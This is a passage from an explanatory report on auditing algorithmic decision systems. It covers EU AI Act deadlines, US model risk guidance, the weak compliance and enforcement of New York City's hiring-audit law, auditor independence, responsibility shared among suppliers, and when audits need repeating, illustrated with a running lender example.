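The EU duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and hiring, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish technical standards.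 Regulators will presume that providers who follow the published standards comply with the corresponding duties. The standards matter most for robustness, because the Act doesn't define how much is "appropriate". The European Commission had proposed making the dates depend on whether standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the duties could begin before the standards exist.

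The duty to keep records is weaker than a duty to build inspectable modules, because a single network could log every application and score without producing a figure like the £150 that a loan officer could check. The amendment does help with proxy tests, which require knowing who belongs to which group. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

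The US guidance replaced a 2011 version and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would cover the lender's neural network but not the four language-model agents. It also excludes simple arithmetic, so if the income module only adds and subtracts, it is not a "model" under the guidance, even though it caused the wrongful refusals. A careful reviewer would still find the error when checking the scoring module's input data, but a bank that reviewed only the models on its list might not.

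The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators that issued the guidance, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so some of these gaps may be temporary.

### New York City's hiring law in practice

New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants about the tool. They risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

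For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers in late 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for published audits and notices. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 with audits and 13 with notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and some may have sent notices only to applicants. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which depends on how heavily they rely on a tool's output, so two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

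Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer has a reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help somebody sue for discrimination, and the employer's lawyers may consider the city's penalties the smaller risk.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) later collected 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The contradiction is smaller than it seems because each audit contains many ratios. A bigger problem was that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 360 of 800 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected only 360 of 1,000 women, and the ratio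 falls to 0.72.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits. Under an extreme assumption about the missing applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Some audits did not use real applicants, and at least one relied on scores from a random number generator. Even a well-conducted audit may miss discrimination elsewhere in the hiring process because, as Cen and Alur point out, the rules don't specify whether an audit must cover the whole process or only the tool.

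Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible for the law relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

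The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, which could change how employers decide whether to publish.

Better enforcement would also need better reports. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every audit report should contain, because regulators and buyers usually see only the report, not the code behind it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. Employers could then no longer remove an embarrassing audit without anyone noticing.

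### When the audited company picks the auditor

New York employers hire their own auditors. The auditors aren't allowed to have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but one that often reports problems may still lose business. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Outsiders can't tell whether the auditor was lenient or employers kept the failures private.

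The best reply is to change who assigns and pays auditors. *Null Compliance* cites research on pollution that found that both companies and their auditors had reported false data. One of the studies, a 2013 experiment in India by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, also tested a remedy. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, and the auditors reported much more truthfully. A city could fund hiring audits the same way through a fee on employers, though it would have to make sure each auditor understood the type of system involved.

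From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in a US state. Independence may be harder to achieve in these audits than in hiring, because few outsiders have the necessary expertise and the developers control access to their models.

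### When several companies share the responsibility

A lender may buy its credit data from one company and its model from another, which may have adapted a model built by a third. Cooper and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands". Each company can blame another, and an applicant cannot find out who is right. New York's law makes this harder by placing duties only on employers, although software suppliers usually train and maintain the tools, so the employer and its auditor may lack the data they need.

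However, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm to its source as an "addressable technical challenge". Records of what passes between modules make the tracing much easier. If a supplier's income module received the correct figures and wrongly returned £150, the supplier made the mistake. If the supplier's documentation specified income before rent and the lender sent income after rent, the mistake was the lender's.

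The applicant shouldn't have to wait for that dispute to end. Cooper and colleagues note that an accountable party need not have caused the harm directly, and may be chosen because it can pay or explain what happened. The lender can therefore compensate the applicant first and recover the money from its supplier later. Its contract with the supplier should give the lender the documentation, change logs, incident reports and right to independent testing that Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend for public bodies.

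The law can also apply directly to suppliers. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company using the score "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then has duties of its own towards the person it scored.

Companies can also avoid blame by describing errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss individual mistakes as part of the expected 6%, and call any larger drop in accuracy a bug. A robustness claim makes the second excuse harder, because the developers have stated beforehand what counts as failure. The claim doesn't determine what they owe each person affected by an error. If the lender wrongly decides 1% of its 10,000 applications, it may be within its stated limit, but 100 people still need their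 decisions corrected.

### When the aim itself is unjust

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes an audit and is then presented to the public with the audit's authority. An auditor can contribute to this without hiding anything. For example, a welfare office could publish an accurate report on its fraud model's error rates, and readers might take the report as evidence that the office was right to build the model.

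Besides recording who chose the objective, they want the audit to examine who controls the system, who gains or loses from it and who can contest its decisions. They also want affected people to influence the objective before anyone uses the system. Some existing procedures allow for this. A framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes a step in which organisations decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but encourages them to involve affected groups only "where appropriate".

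These questions would make a bad objective harder to hide, but they can't stop an organisation determined to pursue it. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients, who called for an end to Smart Check, but the city went ahead with its pilot. A body outside the project, such as an elected council, a regulator or a court, has to be able to reject the aim even when the system works as designed.

### When to audit again

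New York requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one. Many reports also lacked a version number, so readers couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool.

A yearly audit isn't enough for a system that changes more often. If the lender updates its model every month, the audit covers one version in twelve. The lender should also rerun its main tests whenever it retrains a module, receives an update from a supplier, moves the cut-off or starts lending to a new group of customers. If it changes the target label, it has to start over from input vetting.

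The AI Act largely exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin, but Cuatrecasas explains that a significant design change makes all the duties apply, including a formal conformity assessment. This avoids repeating the work for systems that stay the same, but it could also discourage a company from redesigning an old system that has known faults.

Auditors should also return to check whether the organization followed their earlier advice. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that the state comptroller did this for New York City's use of AI and found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. At the lender, a follow-up audit would check that the income module no longer subtracts the rent twice and that all 120 wrongly refused applicants have received a new decision.
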